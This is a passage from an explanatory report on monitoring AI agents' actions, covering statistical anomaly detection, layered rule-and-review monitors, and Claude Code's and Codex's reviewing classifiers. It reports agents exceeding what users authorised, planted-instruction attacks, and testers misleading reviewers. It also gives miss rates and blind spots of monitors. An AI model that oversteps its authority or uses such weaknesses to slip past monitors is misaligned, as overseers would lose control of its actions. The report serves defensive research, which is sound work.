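Under stricter assumptions, a detector can come with a guarantee. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives one that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and within a small error. The paper starts from the example of a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have a clean collection that contains only known species and a new sample that also contains some unknown ones, called aliens. If the biologists know the share $\alpha$ of aliens in the new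 sample, they can work out how aliens score on any anomaly detector without identifying any of them.

Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of known insects with a suspicion score of at most $x$, and let $F_a(x)$ and $F_m(x)$ be the same for aliens and for the mixed sample. Since $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$,

$$F_a(x) = \frac{F_m(x) - (1-\alpha)\,F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 10% of the sample is alien, and at some threshold 94% of the clean collection and 85.1% of the mixed sample score below it. Then the fraction of aliens scoring below the threshold is $F_a = (0.851 - 0.9 \times 0.94)/0.1 = 0.05$. Flagging everything above the threshold catches 95% of the aliens, with a false alarm rate of 6%. The method also works with a poor detector, but the threshold must be lower, which raises more false alarms.

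The division by $\alpha$ is the weak point. If random variation changed the 85.1% to 86.1%, the estimate of missed aliens would rise from 5% to 15%. To keep such errors below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, each of the two collections needs more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

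examples. The table gives the number needed to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, when the algorithm aims for 95%.

| Share of unknown cases | Examples needed in each collection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 trillion |

In practice, fewer examples may be enough, because the formula is cautious. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on artificial data with 1% aliens, aiming to catch 98% of them. It caught 71% with 100 examples in each collection and 93% with 10,000. With 10% aliens and 10,000 examples, it caught 97.5%. On six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

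A firm rarely knows $\alpha$ exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound is enough for the guarantee, but the bound has to be close to the true share. If it is twice the true share, half of the cases the algorithm treats as aliens are ordinary. To catch 95% of that mixture, it has to flag at least 90% of ordinary cases. In their tests, bounds that were at most one percentage point too high raised the false alarm rate by up to 34 points. A firm whose staff inspected 300 of the agent's actions and found nothing unfamiliar could be 95% confident that the share was below 1%. If the true share were one in 100,000, a monitor that used 1% as its bound would flag about 95% of safe actions.

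The guarantee also assumes that future aliens come from the same source as those in the mixed sample. This may be true of species in a river, but not of thieves who change their methods, and Liu and colleagues state that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to detecting unfamiliar cases, not harmful ones, so someone has to examine each alarm, as the biologists would examine each insect.

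## Using rules, regions and a reviewing model together

A layered monitor reduces the work of reviewing the actions that an allowed region flags. Rules settle the cases that people foresaw, the allowed region flags actions outside the agent's usual work, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, judges each flagged action.

### A payment to a new supplier

Suppose the director asks the office agent to order six chairs, for up to £1,500, from Marlow Seating, a company the firm has never used. A bill for £1,380 arrives, and the agent proposes to pay it.

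The monitor first checks its rules, including one that forbids payments above £5,000, and none of them match. It then checks the allowed region, which includes payments only to suppliers in the register. Marlow Seating isn't in the register, so the monitor holds the payment and sends it to the reviewer, along with the director's request and the bill. The supplier, goods and amount fit the request, so the reviewer approves this one payment. Marlow Seating's next bill will also need a review, unless someone adds the company to the register.

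If the bill had been for £13,800, the rule would have blocked it without a review. If nobody had ordered chairs, the reviewer would have found no request to match the bill, and would have refused the payment or asked the director. But the usual £480 to Harrow Paper goes through even if the paper never arrived, because in this design the reviewer only checks actions that the region flags.

A rule that blocks an action should be final, so that a mistaken reviewing model can't override an exact limit. A rule that allows an action should be narrow, because the action then skips every later check.

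### How much a second layer adds

If the rules catch 60% of unsafe actions and the region catches 50%, their combined coverage depends on how much the two overlap. Let $r$ be the rules' coverage and $g$ the share of the rules' misses that the region catches. Then

$$\text{combined coverage} = r + (1-r)\,g$$

If the misses are independent, $g$ is 50% and the combined coverage is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. If the region catches only actions that the rules also catch, $g$ is zero and combined coverage stays at 60%. At best, the region catches everything the rules miss, and combined coverage is 100%. A region that caught only 30% of unsafe actions, all of them missed by the rules, would bring combined coverage to 90%. So when a firm chooses a region to add to its rules, $g$ matters more than the region's overall coverage.

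False alarms from the rules and the region also add up. Suppose the rules wrongly flag 1% of safe actions and the region wrongly flags 5%, again independently. Suppose also that the reviewer examines only actions that the region flags but the rules do not, and that it releases 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones.

| Invented example | Unsafe actions stopped, of 100 | Safe actions stopped, of 10,000 |
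|---|---|---|
| Rules | 60 | 100 |
| Rules and region | 80 | 595 |
| Rules, region and reviewer | 78 | 125 |

The reviewer removes 470 false alarms but misses two unsafe actions. If the region caught nothing that the rules missed, the reviewer would examine 495 safe actions and no unsafe ones.

Two checks can miss the same unsafe actions more often than they would if their errors were independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, a model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89.0%). If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so using both would have stopped 89.6%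 of the commands, only slightly more than auto mode alone.

### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a monitor with 170 rules, seven sequence detectors and a language model for unclear cases. The monitor rewrites disguised commands in plain form, applies the rules and returns the most severe matching verdict (allow, warn, review or block). The sequence detectors look for combinations such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. If the rules return "review", or only a warning that no sequence detector supports, the monitor can pass the case to the language model.

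If nothing matches, the monitor lets the action go ahead, as a rule list does by default. A firm can change this default to "review", so that the monitor works more like an allowed region. The monitor also returns "review" if it can't reach the language model, so a technical fault doesn't silently permit an action.

The table gives results for 630 test cases. A miss is an action that should have been blocked but was allowed, with or without a warning.

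| Monitor | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 85.2% | 0% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Language model (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Rules, then language model | 0.3% | 4.8% |

In the combined test, the language model examined every action that the rules hadn't blocked. Misses fell from 22 of 344 unsafe actions to one. False alarms rose from four of 188 safe actions to nine because the model could only make a verdict stricter. Yang found that it tended to flag routine but less common commands, probably because it had no information about the project's policies.

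Yang wrote both the rules and the test cases, and added rules for cases that the monitor had missed while keeping those cases in the test. The 6.4% therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor misses unforeseen harm. The language model's 1.7% is better evidence about unlisted actions, because nobody adjusted the model to these cases.

In a pilot on another 300 cases, Yang consulted the model only about actions that the rules had marked "warn" or "review". This still achieved about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the extra false alarms. The result suggests that most of the missed actions had already triggered a warning, and that the model helped mainly by giving them a stricter verdict. The tests can't show what the sequence detectors add, because each case was a single action with no history.

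### Reviewing models in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a model now makes most of these decisions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project need no review. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews other actions, including commands and web requests. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and a description of what the user trusts, which by default is only the current code repository. Auto mode uses both rules and a region, but the classifier interprets them instead of applying them as exact checks.

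The classifier works in two stages. A fast check answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

| Stage | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unsafe actions missed (52 real cases) | Unsafe actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

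In the 52 real cases, an agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. The synthetic cases were attempts to send private data elsewhere. Careful reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses on real cases. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The rate also depends heavily on the kind of request. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Auto mode missed 81.0% of all unsafe actions and 70.3% of those the classifier examined. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it examined. Ji and colleagues caution that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Even so, they show that a firm can't assume the 17% will hold for its own requests.

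Anthropic has since changed the classifier. After a two-week trial by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, which is its allowed region, and has to request permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewing agent that decides on these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer changes who approves the requests but leaves the sandbox's limits on files and network connections the same.

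In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Even if all seven refusals were mistakes, the reviewer wrongly blocked fewer than one action in a thousand. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's request and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions.

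An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products for Anthropic by planting instructions that would cause serious harm if followed. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against Anthropic's models, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the test is a weak measure of what auto mode adds. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

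### What a reviewing model adds and which errors it shares

A reviewing model can judge an action that no rule describes, because it can compare the action with what the user asked for. In the Marlow Seating example, it could do this without a rule about chairs.

General knowledge also seems to carry over to new cases better than narrow training does. *OSGuard* (2026) tested monitors for agents that operate a computer. DeAction, a model trained as a guard, caught 21% of unsafe actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only written instructions, caught 48%, so even the better monitor missed more than half.

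A reviewer misses some unsafe actions because it lacks information. The same command to clean and rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its state before the command ran.

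The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a program did damage that nobody had requested. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless program. When a reviewing model read the whole conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model also received the report of effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When it had to predict the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

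The reviewer and the agent may share other errors. In Claude Code and Codex, the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent and may have learned similar habits from similar training. Both also read the same request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work may not include permission to overwrite its history, but the agent and the reviewer may both assume it does.

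Anthropic removes one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier also doesn't see the results of the agent's tools. This protects it from instructions planted in them, but it also means the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail such as a job number. Neither company reports how often its reviewer repeats the agent's misjudgements. The classifier missed 17% of real cases and 5.7% of synthetic ones. Shared errors could explain the difference, but the two sets also contained different kinds of harm.

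Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

### Responses to an exit

When an action falls outside the region, the monitor can block it, ask a person, send it to a reviewing model or try to recover from its effects.

Blocking suits irreversible actions, but a false alarm then blocks legitimate work. This does less harm if the agent receives a reason and can try something else. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it receives. In auto mode, Claude Code escalates to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is available, the run ends.

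Each request for permission uses up some of a person's attention. Unsafe actions are rare, so people nearly always say yes and get used to doing so. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In the test with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Even so, the decline suggests that a firm should ask people only about a few important decisions.

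Besides making errors, a reviewing model adds delay and costs money. In Yang's test, the rules took about 2 milliseconds per action and the language model took more than a second. Caper's reviewer typically took 3.2 seconds per decision, and Caper's tests cost about two cents per task. Contreras and colleagues' ProjGuard reduces the delay and expense by calling a stronger model only when a cheap check raises an alarm.

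Recovery can mean undoing an action afterwards. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command has changed and lets it reverse the changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Reversing changes can't undo the disclosure of a password. Caper avoids some irreversible harm by running the command before anything becomes permanent, which adds 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 to a blocked one. But it can't do a trial run of a bank transfer. Recovery can also mean steering the agent to safety, as ReGuard does. This works only while a safe course of action remains.

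A firm can decide how closely to check an action by how much harm a mistake would do. The office agent could edit invoices freely if the firm keeps old versions. A reviewing model could decide whether to allow a modest payment to a new supplier. A person should phone the supplier before the agent changes the supplier's bank details, because another model reading the same email has no better evidence than the agent.

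### A fair test on novel actions

To find out how much a region adds to a rule list, a tester needs harms that neither was built to catch. The simplest way to get them is to leave out a whole category of harm. SABER, one of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, has eight categories, including information leaks and data destruction. A tester could build the rules and the region without any examples of leaks, test both on leaks, and then repeat this for the other seven categories. The people who write the rules shouldn't know which category is missing, or they may write a broad rule with it in mind. Even then, the harm may not be new to a reviewing model, whose training data probably described most known kinds of harm.

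Apollo used a weaker version of this test. Anthropic had no access to the second set of attacks, and the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report that the first set left out any kind of harm.

A comparison shouldn't choose its novel cases by whether the rules fail on them. SafeAudit (Chen and colleagues) counts a case as new if existing rules fail to prevent it. This is a sensible way to help a rule list grow, but in a comparison those rules would score zero by design.

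Safe test cases matter as much as risky ones. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs risky runs with closely matched harmless ones, and counts a needless block, rewrite or request for help as a false alarm. These pairs show whether a monitor can tell similar cases apart. A fair test also needs safe work of an unfamiliar kind, such as an office move, because allowed regions do worst on such work.

The tester should fix the false alarm rate before measuring coverage. The tester can measure the rules' false alarm rate on separate safe records and adjust the region's threshold to match it, since a rule list usually has no threshold to adjust. The combined monitor has to meet the same rate, or it may catch more simply because it flags more. The test also needs enough unsafe cases. With 52 cases, a measured coverage of 60% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. With 400 cases, the uncertainty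 falls to about five points.

Finally, the monitor should protect agents that its builders didn't use to develop it. Zhang's rules worked far less well on some models than on the one they came from.

No published study appears to have compared rules, a learned region and the two together in this way. The closest is Wu and colleagues' comparison, which used the same model as the agent throughout. The table gives some of their results on 682 SABER tasks.

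| Protection | Tasks with a harmful outcome | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Rules, with a model for unclear cases (CARE) | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Undo after the fact (YoloFS) | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% |

Auto mode and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, so the fairest comparison for auto mode is with the version of Caper that also ran there. Each system attempted each task only once, and Caper's developers ran the test. None of the systems used a region learned from safe behaviour, and Wu and colleagues didn't hold out any category of harm. Their results therefore can't show what share of the rules' misses a region would catch.
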